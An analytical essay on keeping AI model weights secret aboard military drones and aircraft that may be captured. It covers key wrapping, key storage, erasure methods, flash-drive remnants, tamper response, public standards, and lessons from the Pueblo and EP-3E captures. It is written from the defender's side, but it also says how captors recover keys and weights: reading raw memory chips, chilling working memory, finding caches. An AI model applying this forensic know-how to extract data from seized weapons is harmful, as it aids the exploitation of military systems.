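On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Kramer (2026) reported in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that operators had sent the drone towards a petrol station and that onboard software chose the exact target. The software ran on a Jetson Orin, a small computer from the American chipmaker Nvidia that costs a few hundred dollars.

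Ukrainian officials told Kramer that the computer was not encrypted. They could see the terrain images the drone used to navigate and code that showed what it had learned to attack, such as propane tanks. Nvidia confirmed the type of computer from photographs, but only the Ukrainian officials said it was unencrypted. Kramer does not say whether they copied the weights. If they could read the images and the code, they could probably read the weights too.

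The same family of computers is common in other weapons:

- UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian intelligence reveals specifications of Russia's AI-powered V2U strike drone* lists a Jetson Orin and a solid-state drive among the parts of a captured V2U, another Russian attack drone.
- Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *War&Sanctions* (2026) reports a Jetson Orin in a new Russian cruise missile, which may mean that the missile uses AI.
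- Jackson (2026), in *Nvidia AI Computers Keep Turning Up in Russian Drones and Missiles*, searched Ukraine's public database of captured parts and found Nvidia components in seven types of weapon.
- Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* names Helsing and Skydio, two Western drone makers, among the companies that use Jetson computers.

None of these reports describes how the weapons store their models. The Jetson Orin can encrypt its storage and keep a key in its own hardware, but the drone's builder has to set this up. Russia's developers may have decided that encryption was not worth the trouble for an experimental drone with a narrow task, or they may not have thought about it.

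The capture of a Hornet, an American-made attack drone that Ukraine uses, seems to have revealed less. Euromaidan Press' *Russia captures Hornet AI drone that Ukraine uses to cut logistics* reported in May 2026 that Russian forces had taken one apart and understood the hardware, but did not have the software that makes it effective. The article does not explain what protected the software.

Encryption may explain why Russia has not announced that it copied the Hornet's software. So may the programmable self-destruction mode that *American Hornet* (Shumlianskyi, 2026) describes, based on Russian studies of the many wrecks Russia has collected. Russia may also have copied the software and kept quiet about it, just as North Korea never put the Pueblo's cipher machines on display. The lack of an announcement is therefore weak evidence that the Hornet's weights are safe.

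A crash does not reliably protect a drone's data either. Forensic laboratories can remove the memory chips from a damaged drone and try to read them, so a broken circuit board, like the smashed cabinets on the Pueblo, can make the destruction look more complete than it is.

### Two keys for one file

A common way to protect a large file is to encrypt it with one key, then encrypt that key with another. Suppose an army is preparing 500 drones that all carry the same 16-gigabyte model.

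1. At a secure site, a computer generates a random data key of 256 bits and encrypts the weights with it. There are about 10⁷⁷ possible keys of this length, compared with about 10³² ways to wire a KW-7.
2. For each drone, the computer generates another random key, called the wrapping key, and encrypts the data key with it. The result is a wrapped key a few dozen bytes long.
3. Technicians copy the encrypted weights and the drone's wrapped key onto its drive. A captor who reads the drive gets both but cannot decrypt either.
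4. The technicians put the wrapping key somewhere else. It can go into protected hardware, a chip that uses a key without revealing it, or stay at a base that supplies it for each mission.
5. When the drone starts, its computer uses the wrapping key to recover the data key, then uses the data key to decrypt the weights into working memory. It should never write the decrypted weights back to the drive.

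With two layers of encryption, all 500 drones carry the same encrypted file, and technicians can change a drone's wrapping key by replacing a few dozen bytes. Giving each drone its own key with only one layer would mean encrypting the 16-gigabyte file 500 times.

The design also allows cryptographic erasure, which makes encrypted data unreadable by destroying every copy of its key within the captor's reach. A 256-bit key is 32 bytes, so destroying it can be much faster than overwriting 16 gigabytes.

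Changing the wrapping keys does not protect a copy the captor already has. Suppose the captor copies a drone's drive in March, the army changes every wrapping key in April, and a spy sells the captor the March key in May. The captor can still open its March copy, and the data key inside also opens the weights on the other 499 drones unless the army has re-encrypted them with a new data key. The Pueblo's expired November keys were dangerous for the same reason.

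In one respect, a captured AI machine such as a drone is easier to exploit than a captured KW-7. The KW-7's captor needed intercepted messages as well as a key, but the drone's drive already holds the encrypted weights, so its captor needs only the key.

Encrypting the weights also doesn't hide the hardware. NSA's internal history of the Pueblo affair records that the agency's director, Marshall Carter, warned Congress in 1969 that the captured cipher machines could help communist countries predict future American designs and improve their own equipment. Russian engineers can similarly learn from a Hornet's motor, cameras and radios without decrypting anything.

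### Where to keep the wrapping key

The owner can store the wrapping key on the device permanently, load it before departure, or send it by radio. This choice and the state of the machine both affect what a captor gets. An "off" machine has no power and has lost the contents of its working memory. A "locked" machine has power but will not accept commands until someone enters a code. A "running" machine is using the model.

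| Wrapping key | Captured off | Captured locked | Captured running | If the radio link fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the device permanently | Encrypted weights, and a chip containing the key | The same, and possibly decrypted weights in memory | Decrypted weights in memory | The machine works normally |
| Loaded before departure | Encrypted weights only, if the key was in memory that needs power | Encrypted weights, and the key if the machine kept it when it locked | Decrypted weights in memory | The machine works until it restarts, then needs someone to load the key again |
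| Sent by radio | Encrypted weights, and the credentials for requesting a key | The same, and the key if the machine kept it when it locked | Decrypted weights in memory | The machine cannot start the model, but can keep running one it has already started |

The "running" column is the same for all three designs because a computer running an ordinary model must hold the weights in a form it can calculate with, and someone who gets into its memory then does not need the key. Some processors encrypt their working memory, which makes the weights harder to read. Where the owner keeps the wrapping key therefore matters most if the machine loses power or locks itself before the captor reaches it.

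Storing the key permanently on the device is the most convenient design, because the machine can start anywhere without help. But if it starts without a code, a captor can switch it on and it will decrypt its own model. The chip may still keep the key secret, and the captor may not be able to copy the weights straight away, but the captor can run the model and study how it behaves.

Requiring a code solves that problem for a vehicle with a crew. The captor then has to extract the key from the chip, but can work on the machine in a laboratory for months. Protected hardware makes this harder, but recent research is a reason not to rely on it alone. In 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University extracted secret keys from servers with current Intel and AMD processors, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. Intel and AMD had not designed those protections to withstand someone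 with physical access to the machine. The experiments used running servers, so they provide little evidence about how long the chip in a switched-off drone would protect its key.

The key can be **loaded before departure**, as crews did with the cipher machines on the Pueblo and the EP-3E. This suits any vehicle that leaves from a base. If the machine holds the key only in memory that needs power, a crash that disconnects the battery erases the key without any action by the crew. However, a brief power failure during a mission also erases the key, so the machine restarts without its model.

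Loading a key before each flight would add little work for the operators of some drones. Calibre Defence describes operators loading navigation images onto the V2U's computer before each flight, and they could load a key at the same time. The equipment that loads the keys would then need protection too. The Record reported that hackers had broken into the servers that distribute Russian software for converting consumer drones to military use. Service centres install this software from specially prepared laptops. The developers said the software was intact, but they told drone operators to disconnect their terminals. A similar attack on a key-loading system could ground a fleet or expose its keys.

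An owner who sends the key by radio can withhold it from a machine they believe an enemy has captured. But the owner has to know about the capture, since an enemy could use the machine's credentials to request a key. The radio link also has to work when the model starts, in places where an enemy may be jamming it.

Some drones cannot use this design. The Russian drones at Zaporizhzhia had no antennas for contact with an operator and sent no radio signals, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the New York Times investigation. Any key protecting their models would therefore have had to be on board at take-off. Sources differ on whether an operator can control the V2U. Bondar cites Ukrainian analysis of captured V2Us that found no parts for operator control, while UNITED24 Media says an operator can take over through a mobile-phone SIM card. They may have been describing different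 versions.

Designers can also split the wrapping key between two places. The KW-7's rule for combining bits, 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ, works well for this. A real key would have 256 bits, but in a five-bit example, if the chip holds 10110 and the base loads 01101, the machine combines them to get the key, 11011. A captor who extracts 10110 from the chip learns nothing about the key, because the missing part could turn it into any of the 32 possible five-bit keys.

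A split key seems better than any of the three designs alone for a machine that leaves from a base. A captor who finds the machine switched off has to break into the chip for one half of the key and steal the other half from the base. A spy at the base who copies the loaded half also needs the chip. The machine does not depend on a radio link, but it still cannot restart by itself after a power failure.

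### Why a new key cannot recall a model

The owner of a captured AI machine can replace its keys as quickly as the United States replaced most of the EP-3E's. The captor would then be unable to open the next version of the model, as long as the owner encrypts it with a new data key. But if the captor has already decrypted the current version, it has a working copy of the weights that no longer depends on any key, just as China could keep using the EP-3E's signal-analysis software whatever the United States did with its ciphers.

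Frequent key changes also protect a model less than they protect messages. A single day's KW-7 key exposed only about a thirtieth of a network's traffic for the month, but a thief who gets a drone's drive and one day's wrapping key can decrypt the entire model. Daily changes only reduce the chance that a stolen key will work on a captured machine.

The owner could train a new model and withdraw the old one. This would help if the captor had been using its copy to design camouflage, because the camouflage might not fool the new model. But two models trained on similar pictures often make similar mistakes, so the owner would have to test the new one against whatever the captor had probably learned. The captor could also keep using the old model in its own weapons.

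Losing some models would matter much less. Bondar describes Russian developers building narrow functions into their drones, such as navigation and target recognition. Losing a model built for one of these functions exposes that function and little else. An army that puts a large general-purpose model on the same drone, because the hardware can run it, repeats the mistake of sending the EP-3E to watch China with papers on the Persian Gulf. A captured model also loses value as developers release better ones that anyone can download.

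### Shared keys and insiders

Giving every machine the same wrapping key makes a fleet easier to run but slow to secure after one machine is lost. Similarly, the United States needed 11 days to replace the widely shared GPS key.

A drone fleet could lose many machines in that time. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) cites a defence source for a total of more than 10,000 in three months. That is about 110 a day, or 1,200 in 11 days. There is no public information on how Hornets use keys, but if they shared one and replacing it took 11 days, all 1,200 could be flying with a key the enemy already had.

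The Pueblo and the EP-3E were captured 33 years apart, whereas an army using one-way attack drones loses every drone it launches. Most explode, but some come down intact. If 1 per cent of 10,000 drones came down intact, the enemy would have 100 to work on.

If each drone had its own wrapping key, a key taken from one could not be used to decrypt the weights on another. But since every drone carries the same weights, the enemy needs to succeed only once. Suppose it has a 1 per cent chance of decrypting the weights on any one captured drone. If the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once with 100 captured drones is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.

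In practice the attempts would not be independent. The drones have the same chip, so an enemy that learns to break into one can probably break into the rest, and if the chip is secure enough, all 100 attempts may fail. Having more drones still helps the enemy, because its engineers can ruin dozens while they learn. Chinese engineers had only one EP-3E, though it carried several computers.

An insider could defeat the separation of key and model, as John Walker did for the KW-7. The key would be easier to steal than the weights, because a 256-bit key fits on a slip of paper as 64 letters and digits, while the model in the example takes up 16 gigabytes. If the enemy has already captured a drone, the insider needs to steal only the key.

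Electronic keys give the owner some defences that the Navy lacked against Walker. A loading device can transfer a key without displaying it, which leaves nothing to photograph. The system can also record every key it issues, which would reveal an employee who requested keys for drones that never flew. Neither measure would reliably stop an administrator who can read the keys directly and alter the records. The owner can make this harder by requiring two people to approve any access to the keys and by keeping the people who manage the keys away from the model's weights.

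### Waiting for the cipher to weaken

A captor without the key can store the encrypted weights, as the Soviet Union stored American messages, and hope that someone later breaks the cipher. Sabin (2026), in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*, reports that the NSA believes adversaries are already collecting encrypted data in the hope that advances in AI will let them decrypt it.

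In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies said the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and were not an immediate threat to the public. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods.

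The effect on encrypted weights depends on the type of cipher. A symmetric cipher, the usual choice for large files, uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt. Public-key cryptography lets two computers that share no secret agree on a key over an open link. The companies urged everyone to move faster to post-quantum standards, which replace today's public-key methods with ones designed to withstand quantum computers, and said these standards do not have the same weaknesses. The flaws are therefore probably in public-key methods, and nothing in the announcement shows that the encryption of stored files has become weaker.

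AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher, scrambles data in 10 to 14 rounds, depending on the length of the key. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes a new attack, found with an AI model, on a version with fewer rounds. The attack does not affect any system in use, but cryptographers study reduced versions partly to judge the full cipher's safety margin. A captor can keep an encrypted file and wait for that margin to shrink.

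This makes sending wrapping keys by radio riskier if the link relies on public-key cryptography. A listener could record the exchange, capture the drone later, and recover the wrapping key once the public-key method fails. Loading the key by cable at the base gives the enemy no transmission to record.

The US government is also preparing to replace its ciphers. On 2 December, NSA told operators of national security systems to list the public-key methods they use and decide what to do about equipment they cannot update (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). New national security purchases must use quantum-resistant methods from 1 January 2027. In its advisory, NSA treated the ability to replace a cipher as at least as important as the cipher's strength. This is sensible, since Anthropic had just published research that made it slightly less confident in the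 mathematics behind two of the new standards, although it had found no practical way to break them.

An army can replace the cipher on machines it still has, but a file on a captured drive stays encrypted with the cipher in use on the day of the capture. The owner therefore has to decide before departure how long the weights need to stay secret. A model that recognises trucks may be out of date within a year or two, long before anyone is likely to break AES. A model trained to identify submarines by their radio signals could reveal intelligence methods that took decades to develop, so its owner should be reluctant to put it on any machine an enemy could capture, even with strong encryption.

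## How onboard keys and models are erased, and how erasure fails

Encryption does not protect a model if the machine still holds the key, or a decrypted copy of the weights, when the captor reaches it. The crew or the machine must erase both before then. The Pueblo's crew had hammers for destroying equipment, and the EP-3E's crew had a hatchet. Data on a computer can be erased faster, but this can also leave readable copies behind.

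### Three methods

*Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for civilian agencies, grades erasure by the effort needed to undo it. "Clearing" a drive stops someone from reading the old data through the drive's normal connection. "Purging" it prevents recovery even in a state-of-the-art laboratory. "Destroying" it also prevents laboratory recovery and leaves the drive unusable. A government that captures a military machine will have a laboratory, so clearing is not enough.

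Overwriting a model takes much longer than overwriting a key. Suppose a vehicle carries a model with 70 billion weights (also called parameters), stored at 4 bits each. The file occupies 70 billion × 4 ÷ 8 = 35 billion bytes, or 35 GB. A drive that writes 2 GB a second needs 17.5 seconds to overwrite it once. A 256-bit key is only 32 bytes, about a billionth of the size.

| Method | Steps | Time | Power | How to check |
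|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical destruction | Take out the drive and burn or melt every memory chip | Probably minutes | None from the machine, but a strong source of heat | Inspect the remains |
| Overwriting | Find every copy of the model and write other data over it | 17.5 seconds per pass in the example | The computer and drive must run throughout | Read the drive back, though this covers only the areas the computer can reach |
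| Cryptographic erasure | Erase every copy of the key, then any decrypted weights | Usually a fraction of a second for the key | A brief supply, or none if the key's memory needs power to keep its contents | Confirm that the erase command finished and that the machine can no longer load the model |

Real drives may be much slower than the one in the example. *Beyond Algorithmic Proofs* (2025), a paper on secure file deletion, gives 1.2 hours for one overwrite of 500 GB, or about 116 MB a second. At that speed, overwriting the 35 GB model once would take five minutes. An old Pentagon standard recommended at least three passes. Three would take 15 minutes, which is most of the time the EP-3E's crew had to destroy material in the air. Chandramouli and Hibbard advise against multiple passes because the extra passes add very little protection.

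The difference in energy matters after a crash. If the computer and drive together draw 40 watts, the 17.5-second overwrite uses 700 joules, while erasing a key in a tenth of a second uses 4 joules. A small one-farad capacitor charged to 5 volts stores 12.5 joules, enough to finish erasing the key if the main battery breaks loose, but not enough to power the overwrite for even half a second.

A crew can rarely destroy a drive properly by physical means. Chandramouli and Hibbard warn that bending or cutting a drive, or shooting a hole through it, may leave parts that a laboratory can read. They would limit even shredding and pulverising to the least sensitive data as drives become denser. If a memory chip stores 128 GB on 100 square millimetres of silicon, the whole 35 GB model would fit on about 27 square millimetres, a square roughly 5 millimetres across. Reading a broken fragment would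 be extremely difficult, but a crew member with a hatchet cannot be sure of breaking every chip.

Hitting the drive before trying to erase it can also rule out the better methods, because a computer cannot overwrite a drive that no longer works. A crew should start the erase command before hitting the drive with a hatchet.

### Why overwriting misses data on flash drives

Most portable computers now store data in flash memory, which cannot overwrite data in place. It writes in small units called pages but erases only in much larger blocks, and each block wears out after a limited number of erasures. A controller inside the drive therefore moves data around to spread the wear (wear levelling) and keeps a map of where the data is.

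Suppose a file containing a key is on page 7, and a program overwrites the file with zeros:

1. The controller writes the zeros to an empty page, say page 812.
2. It changes the map so that the file now points to page 812.
3. It marks page 7 as out of date, but leaves the key there until it needs to erase that block.

If the program reads the file back, it gets zeros and reports success. A laboratory that removes the memory chip and reads it directly can still find the key on page 7.

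Drives also have spare blocks that the computer cannot address, which they use to replace worn blocks and work faster. Chandramouli and Hibbard give the example of a drive with 1,024 GB of memory that offers its user only 900 GB. The other 124 GB could hold three copies of the example model. In the worst case, the controller could write all 35 GB of replacement data into empty blocks and leave every weight intact. Filling all 900 GB of visible space would be more thorough, but it would take seven and a half minutes at 2 GB a second and could still miss data in the spare blocks.

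Wei, Grupp and colleagues tested this in 2011 in *Reliably Erasing Data From Flash-Based Solid State Drives* by erasing drives and then reading the raw chips. Overwriting the entire visible space twice usually removed the data, but not always. *Beyond Algorithmic Proofs* cites earlier research that 4 to 75 per cent of the data on a solid-state drive may survive overwriting, which would be 1.4 to 26 GB for the example model.

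An incomplete model might still be useful. If the owner had adapted a model that anyone can download, the captor could fill the gaps with the public weights and test the result. A failed overwrite is likely to leave a key whole, because all 32 bytes normally sit on one page.

Many drives have built-in erase commands that also reach the spare blocks. These commands are the better choice, but the owner has to trust that the manufacturer made them work. Wei and colleagues found that the commands were effective when implemented correctly, but that manufacturers sometimes got them wrong.

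The names of the erase commands are also easy to confuse. *In Search of Lost Data* (2025) describes the commands for eMMC, flash storage built into many small devices. The ordinary Erase command leaves the timing of removal to the device. An older command, Secure TRIM, first marked the blocks and then removed them. If a program wrote to a marked block between those steps, the newest copy lost its mark and survived. The current method is to send Erase or the related TRIM command, which detaches the data from the map, and then Sanitize, which forces the device to remove all detached data. A program that sent only Sanitize would remove old remnants but leave the current model file.

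### How a key can survive

Cryptographic erasure avoids having to remove 35 GB, but only if no copy of the key survives. Chandramouli and Hibbard warn against relying on it when someone has backed up the key outside the device, unless the organisation is confident about how it stored and managed the copy. A base can use its copy to restore a machine after an accidental erasure, but a spy who steals that copy can open the captured drive. The base should therefore destroy its copy once it knows the machine is lost.

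A key stored in flash memory can survive on an out-of-date page, like any other data. Encryption software often keeps keys in ordinary files on the drive and may be unable to reach every old copy. Self-encrypting drives, which encrypt everything they store, have an advantage because their controllers can directly address the location of the key.

Some drives delay deleting a key, which gives a captor a short time to recover it. *Device-Level Optimization Techniques for Solid-State Drives* (2025), a survey, describes several proposed remedies. One, FlashFox, corrupts the data immediately instead of waiting for the drive to delete the key. Another, for small connected devices, destroys the key and erases part of the data, so a captor who recovered the key would still have an incomplete file.

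Cryptographic erasure can also fail if technicians copy the model to a drive unencrypted, test it, and then turn on encryption. The drive's spare blocks may still contain the unencrypted model, and destroying the key does not erase that copy. Chandramouli and Hibbard advise against using cryptographic erasure on such a drive unless somebody properly erased it before turning on encryption. Encrypting the weights before they reach the vehicle's drive avoids the problem.

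Erasing part of a key may not be enough. If a fault leaves 216 of its 256 bits readable, the captor has to guess only the other 40, and a fast computer could try all of the roughly 1.1 trillion possibilities. Erasing 128 bits would leave about 3 × 10³⁸ possibilities, far too many to try.

Cryptographic erasure is also hard to confirm, because the encrypted file looks the same afterwards, so the operator depends on the device's own report. Chandramouli and Hibbard include a sample manufacturer's statement about an imaginary drive. If this drive finds a defect where it stores a key, it tries to rewrite that spot, carries on, and reports success if everything else worked. A military buyer should reject a drive like that, since the defective spot may still contain the key.

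### Copies in working memory and caches

Erasing the key on the drive does not remove a running model's weights from working memory. The data key may also be there if the program kept it after decrypting the file. In many machines the graphics processor has its own memory, which holds another copy of the weights.

Working memory stores each bit as a small electric charge, which drains away once the power is off. This usually takes seconds but can take much longer in the cold, so a captor who quickly chills the chips may be able to read them. Overwriting the memory is safer than just switching off the power. At an illustrative 100 GB a second, a computer could overwrite the 35 GB of weights in about a third of a second, if it still had power and the erasure program had not crashed.

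Caches, the copies a computer keeps to save time, are easier to overlook. When working memory is full, the operating system may move part of it to the drive. If a program crashes, the system may save a snapshot of its memory for engineers to examine. Software that prepares a model for a particular processor often saves the converted version, including the weights, as a separate file. Any of these can leave readable weights on a drive even if the official model file is properly encrypted. *Beyond Algorithmic Proofs* lists cache remnants and poor key management among the ways encryption-based deletion fails in practice, even with a strong cipher.

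The owner can prevent most of this by turning off crash snapshots, keeping the operating system from moving memory to the drive, and encrypting the whole drive as well as the model file. Whole-drive encryption protects even the caches nobody thought of, as long as the drive's key is erased too.

### Tamper response

A crew may be too injured or busy to erase the keys, and a drone has no crew, so designers can make a machine erase its own keys when someone tries to open it. A typical design puts the keys in a small memory inside a sealed case, with a controller and a battery. Fine wires run through the walls of the case, and other sensors may detect light, unusual temperatures or changes in voltage. If a wire breaks or a reading goes out of range, the controller overwrites the keys and cuts power to the memory. It should also signal the main computer to overwrite the decrypted model weights,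 which are outside the sealed case.

If a battery powers the key memory, the key disappears when the battery dies. If the key is in permanent memory and the battery powers only the tamper sensors, the key remains but the alarm stops working, so a captor could open the case without setting it off. Battery-backed key memory is therefore the better design for a machine likely to be captured, even though it needs more maintenance.

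Physical damage can erase keys unintentionally or prevent their erasure. A crash might break a sensor wire and trigger erasure, which is usually what the owner wants. It might instead break the connection between the sensors and the controller, or damage the controller before it can overwrite anything. A good design erases the keys when the controller loses its connection to the sensors.

The same sensitivity produces false alarms. A hard landing, extreme cold or a careless technician could trigger an erasure. If each machine had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm per day, an army with 500 machines would lose one machine's keys every two days on average. Losing keys would be a nuisance at a base with spares, but it could end a mission in the field.

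Sensors also cannot detect every capture. If soldiers pick up an intact drone and leave its case shut, no sensor trips, so the owner needs another way to trigger erasure at the moment of capture.

### What the public standards cover

The current NIST guidelines on erasing storage are *Special Publication 800-88, Revision 2*, from September 2025. The points above from Chandramouli and Hibbard are in the public draft from July 2025. According to NIST's announcement of the final version, *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025), NIST expanded the advice on cryptographic erasure but removed the detailed instructions for almost every other method. It now refers readers to the engineering standard IEEE 2883, NSA's specifications, or a standard approved by their own organisation.

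The guidelines are better suited to a company retiring the servers that held a model than to a vehicle about to be captured, because they assume an organisation with time to choose a method, check the result and fill in a certificate for each drive. The draft recommends concentrating on storage that keeps its contents without power, which is sensible for a computer being recycled but would miss the weights in a running machine's memory. The guidelines also do not apply to national security systems unless the officials responsible for those systems approve, so they would not normally bind the builder of a military drone.

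FIPS 140-3, a 2019 federal standard, covers cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data and manages the keys. NIST says that federal agencies must use the standard for the modules they operate, and that it has four security levels. According to *Tidying Up*, an engineering article on zeroization, the standard requires a module to overwrite its secrets with zeros, ones or random data, and to treat the overwritten values as inaccessible. The module must also erase any checksums calculated from the secrets and show the user whether erasure has finished.

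Allowing ones as well as zeros helps because some chips store permanent keys in memory where each bit can change only once, for example from zero to one. Such a chip cannot reset its bits to zero, but it can erase a key by setting every remaining bit to one. The completion signal also gives a crew better evidence of erasure than visible damage does.

At level 3, a module must also erase its secrets if it detects tampering, according to *FIPS 140-3 Explained*, a guide by the security company SecureW2. A drone builder who wants automatic erasure should therefore choose a module certified to level 3 or higher. But even the highest level covers only the module. Once the module has released the data key and the main processor has decrypted the weights, they are in ordinary memory, and the standard does not require anyone to erase them.

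US anti-tamper policy covers the whole weapon but gives little detail on how to protect it. The Department of Defense's *Anti-Tamper (AT)* (2015) defines anti-tamper as engineering meant to "prevent or delay" the exploitation of critical program information in American weapons, including exported ones. It requires each military department to plan and test these protections, with evaluations independent of the programme that built the weapon, and requires the NSA to confirm that the cryptography is as strong as the rest of the protection. It does not specify an erasure method, a time limit or a pass mark. The department, now the Department of War, last amended the directive in December 2020, and its *DoW Issuances*, a list with changes up to June 2026, still shows that version.

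Whether the policy covers an AI model depends on what counts as critical program information. The Department of Defense's *Critical Program Information (CPI) Identification and Protection* (2015) defines it as the parts of an American capability that give American forces a technical advantage and whose compromise would undermine their military superiority. Its examples include "software algorithms" but not model weights. A model that the military trained to recognise submarines would probably qualify, but one that anyone can download probably would not, because such information is normally unique to the department, according to *Critical Program Information Risk Assessment* from DAU, the Pentagon's university for acquisition staff.

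The definition also covers training and maintenance equipment. This is useful because a laptop that technicians use to load the model may hold the same weights as the vehicle, and people are likely to forget it if the erasure plan covers only the vehicle.

### What to erase first

None of these documents lists the steps a crew should take, in order, for a machine with a model aboard. The order below puts the quickest and most valuable steps first, so that an interruption leaves the least important work undone. It assumes that the drive holds only encrypted weights.

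1. **Keys.** Erase the wrapping key and the data key, including any copies in working memory and in devices used for loading keys. Keep the radio's key until the last message has gone. This step should take less than a second.
2. **Working memory.** Stop the model and overwrite its weights in the main memory and the graphics processor's memory. This also removes recent inputs and answers. Do it before cutting the power.
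3. **Caches.** Erase converted model files, crash snapshots and any memory that the operating system moved to the drive. If the whole drive is encrypted, destroying its key in step 1 has already made these unreadable.
4. **Mission data.** Erase images, maps, target lists, logs and any documents the model could search. These may reveal more than the model does. They should have their own key, which the crew can destroy in step 1 once the mission no longer needs them.
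5. **Storage.** Send the drive's built-in erase command, and overwrite the visible space if time remains. Then destroy the drive or jettison it. This protects against a forgotten copy of the key, and against a cipher that someone breaks years later.

If the weights on the drive are not encrypted, erasing keys will not protect them, so the fifth step should start at once. That step needs minutes of power and a working drive, which are least likely to be available in an emergency.

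A single command should carry out the first four steps, because a crew under fire will not remember a list of file names. The owner also has to test the command on real machines, because an "erase complete" message shows only that the program finished running. Engineers should run the command on a spare vehicle, then remove the memory chips and search them for keys and weights, as Wei and colleagues did with their drives.

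## When to order destruction if capture is uncertain

A commander who waits until capture is certain may have no time left to destroy anything, but one who acts at the first sign of trouble may destroy radios, keys and software that the crew still needs, when they might have escaped capture anyway. The Pueblo's captain gave the order too late. The EP-3E's crew got rid of most of its keys in time, but also cut off its own secure radio contact while the plane was still in danger.

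### Why the Pueblo's danger looked routine

The Pueblo's sister ship, the Banner, had sailed on similar missions since 1965, and hostile boats had threatened it without seizing it. *Chapter Eight* (2019), an online copy of a chapter from James Bamford's *Body of Secrets*, describes the Banner's first patrol, which went within four miles of the Siberian coast to test the Soviet reaction. Soviet destroyers and patrol boats rushed at the ship, sometimes coming within 25 yards before turning away. The captain headed back to Japan, mainly because he feared that ice and a new storm would capsize the ship. Several hours later, his headquarters ordered him to turn around and told him not to be intimidated.

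The Banner came home, but accounts differ on how North Korea treated it. According to NSA's *The TRS Program Part II*, a short history of the Pueblo's capture, the Banner had followed the same route about a year earlier and was "harassed, but not impeded". Mobley writes that North Korea did not react to it.

American commanders could reasonably conclude that such encounters usually ended with the other side leaving. But the Soviet Union had a reason not to start seizing other countries' ships, since its own spy ships could be seized in return. North Korea's small navy stayed near its own coast, so it had much less reason to fear retaliation of that kind.

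On 23 December 1967 the US Pacific Command asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff to approve the Pueblo's patrol. In its message, reproduced in NSA's *USS Pueblo AGER 2 Background Information*, the command rated the risk as minimal because the ship would stay in international waters. One aim listed in the same message was to find out how North Korea would react to an intelligence ship operating openly near its coast. The planners had therefore rated the risk before they knew what that reaction would be.

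According to Prados and Cheevers, every higher level of command, including the White House committee that reviewed spy missions, accepted the rating. President Lyndon Johnson's policy was to approve only missions with minimal risk, so anyone who wanted the patrol to go ahead had a reason to rate its risk as minimal. The reviewers also had little time for it. The NSA historian Johnson notes that they handled hundreds of missions a month and that this one reached them over the year-end holidays.

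### NSA's warning

On 29 December NSA sent a routine-priority message about the risk estimate to the Joint Reconnaissance Center, the Pentagon office handling the request. NSA pointed out that North Korea's air force had been extremely sensitive to reconnaissance flights since early 1965, when it badly damaged an American plane, and had been supporting the navy since late 1966. North Korea also reacted to any South Korean naval or fishing vessel near its coast, and its coastal guns had sunk one naval vessel in January 1967. It generally ignored internationally recognised boundaries in the air.

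NSA then added that it had no evidence of North Korean vessels harassing anyone more than 12 nautical miles from the coast. This could have seemed reassuring, since the Pueblo's orders were to stay at least 13 miles out. But it was weak evidence of safety, because North Korea had had few chances to harass ships there. *Pueblo* (Mobley, 2001) cites a CIA finding that few South Korean or American ships ever approached that coast.

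Eugene Sheck, an NSA official who helped plan the mission, recalled that a junior analyst's first draft was a strident warning that recommended cancelling the patrol. According to Mobley, Sheck's superiors and colleagues softened it to avoid interfering in a Navy operation. They cut the list of recipients and added a sentence explaining that NSA did not mean to criticise the Navy's proposal. The final version did not contain the word "warning".

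The Joint Reconnaissance Center forwarded the message to Pacific Command, whose estimate the message questioned. Johnson writes that Pacific Command "paid no mind". The Joint Chiefs approved the patrol on 2 January.

Mobley thinks a better-presented message would probably have stopped the mission, or at least forced the military to reconsider the rating, but that may be too hopeful. In early 1967 NSA had sent a similar advisory about the Banner to many more Navy commands. The Navy sent the ship anyway, and it came back. A second warning a year later probably looked like another false alarm.

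The danger increased after the Pueblo sailed. Around 11 January the North Korean navy chased 300 South Korean fishing boats, captured two and capsized a third. On 20 January North Korea complained to the United Nations Command about "spy boats" among the fishing fleets. The next day North Korean commandos tried to kill South Korea's president in Seoul. Cheevers found no evidence that anyone told the Pueblo about the attack, although the ship received thousands of other intelligence messages.

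On 22 January two North Korean trawlers circled the Pueblo, came within 30 yards by Mobley's account, and left harmlessly. Stars and Stripes (1969) reported Bucher's later testimony that when a submarine chaser arrived the next day, he thought it was just harassment.

Bucher may even have been right at first. The CIA thought it possible that North Korea originally meant only to drive the ship away, and decided to take it when no American forces came to help. In that case, Bucher had to act on the probability of capture. Even with perfect intelligence, he could not have known at noon that the ship would be captured, because the North Koreans had not yet decided to take it.

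### The EP-3 squadron's 6,000-foot rule

The EP-3E's squadron required the crew to destroy classified material before landing in hostile territory or ditching in water less than 6,000 feet deep. In deeper water, the crew was supposed to leave everything aboard and let it sink with the plane.

This is sensible when a crew knows where the plane will end up. But in under half an hour, Osborn's crew prepared first to bail out, then to ditch, and finally to land. The rule, as U.S. Navy and NSA investigators describe it, did not cover bailing out and could require opposite actions for ditching and landing. The COMINT evaluator expected to ditch and kept the satchels aboard, as the rule required over deep water.

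A crew also had to know the depth of the water beneath a plane that might not hold its course. Because the sea becomes shallower towards the coast, the correct instruction could change during the flight.

Throwing the papers out over deep water would have avoided most of these problems.

| How the flight ends | Papers kept aboard | Papers thrown out over deep water |
|---|---|---|
| Ditching in deep water | On the deep seabed | On the deep seabed |
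| Ditching in shallow water | In a wreck that divers can reach | On the deep seabed |
| Landing in China | In Chinese hands | On the deep seabed |
| Landing at a friendly airfield | Safe | Lost, but the base can replace any it has copied |

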